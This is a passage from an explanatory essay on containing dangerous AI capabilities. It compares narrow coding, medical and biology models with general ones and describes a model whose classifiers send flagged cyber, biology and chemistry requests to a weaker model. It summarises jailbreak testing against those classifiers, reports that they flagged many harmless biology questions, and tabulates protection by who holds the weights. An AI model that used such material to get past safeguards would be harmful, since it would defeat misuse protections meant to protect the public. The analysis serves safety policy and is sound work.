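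Its training also included writing secure code and repairing security flaws. A programming assistant should be able to do both, but the same practice teaches a model to recognise flaws that an attacker could use. Confining a model to programming therefore doesn't separate the useful skill from the dangerous one.

Medical models show a similar pattern. The Korean company NAVER made KMed-31B by training Google's Gemma-4-31B further in medicine. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the training raised the model's score on difficult health conversations from 23.8 to 51.5, above Claude Opus 5's 42.3. The scores are not adjusted for length, and longer answers tend to score higher. On diagnosis and treatment questions from published cases, the model scored 77.9%, almost the same as before its medical training and 11 points below Opus 5. The training seems to have improved how the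 model answers patients and doctors more than what it knows about medicine.

KMed-31B also kept its general skills. The version that answers without extended reasoning scored 83.5% in advanced science, up from 80.3%, and 88.2% in following instructions, down from 90.9%. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports larger losses, with medical training lowering the general average in four of six models. Most of the loss was in following instructions, and losing that ability makes a model less useful but doesn't remove dangerous knowledge.

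Comparisons between medical and general models give mixed results, mainly because they compare different things. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medically trained models usually did better than the general models they were built from. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared models of all sizes, and the general model GPT-5.2 did much better than any specialised medical model. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), doctors preferred a specialised clinical tool to three leading general models, though an earlier study had found the opposite. *Expert Evaluation* attributes the tool's success to engineering and customisation, so a developer could probably build something similar around a general model.

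General models have started to beat specialists at some biology tasks. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their trillion-parameter science model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying information. On a test of protein fluorescence, the larger model scored 78.1 and the specialist 2.6. Zou, Zhu and colleagues had also rewritten the training text to make it more fluent, so breadth may not be the main reason for the difference.

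In a more direct case, Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models did better than dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, although nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic says this is the simplest trait of the virus to predict. *AI for Biologists* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that one general model will suit all of biology: the field's data are so varied, and larger protein models don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones.

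Protein models are among the narrowest useful models, but a general model can operate them. Anthropic says that in a drug-design study, Mythos 5, working without human help, chose and ran protein-design tools and recovered from failures. Nine of the study's 14 targets yielded strong candidates. A narrow model may therefore be harmless by itself and still add to what a general model can do.

### Restricting use instead of ability

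Anthropic took the opposite approach in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with restrictions on its use. Classifiers look for requests that involve risky uses of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that try to copy the model's skills into another model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

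In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks when nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly any request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The classifiers also flagged harmless requests, and at launch Fable redirected most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

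This arrangement works because Opus 4.8 is bad at the dangerous tasks, as its ExploitBench results showed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* likewise reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. But the arrangement works only if the substitute remains weak at those tasks. By September, Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, so it could not safely take over flagged requests without safeguards of its own.

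How much protection each approach gives depends on who has the weights:

| Approach | Only the developer has the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| General model with filters on its use | Stops most misuse, unless someone gets past the filters | No protection |
| General model narrowed after training | Gives poor answers to risky requests even if the filters miss them | Little protection if brief further training restores the skill |
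| Narrow model that never learned the skill | Gives poor answers to risky requests even if the filters miss them | Someone has to teach the model the skill, and perhaps the simpler skills it builds on |

When the developer keeps the weights private, restricting use is more flexible than leaving a skill out of the model. Anthropic planned to switch off Fable's biology safeguards for approved researchers while leaving the cyber safeguards on. That would be impossible if the model had never learned biology. The drawback is that anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos 5.

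Once a model's weights are public, only a limit on its ability can help. A truly narrow model might then be safer than a general model trained on filtered data, because an attacker would have to teach it more than the missing subject. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, networks that had never been trained on the easy tasks failed to learn the hard one from 2 billion examples. That protection would be much weaker for a programming model, which already has most of the simpler skills needed to write exploits.
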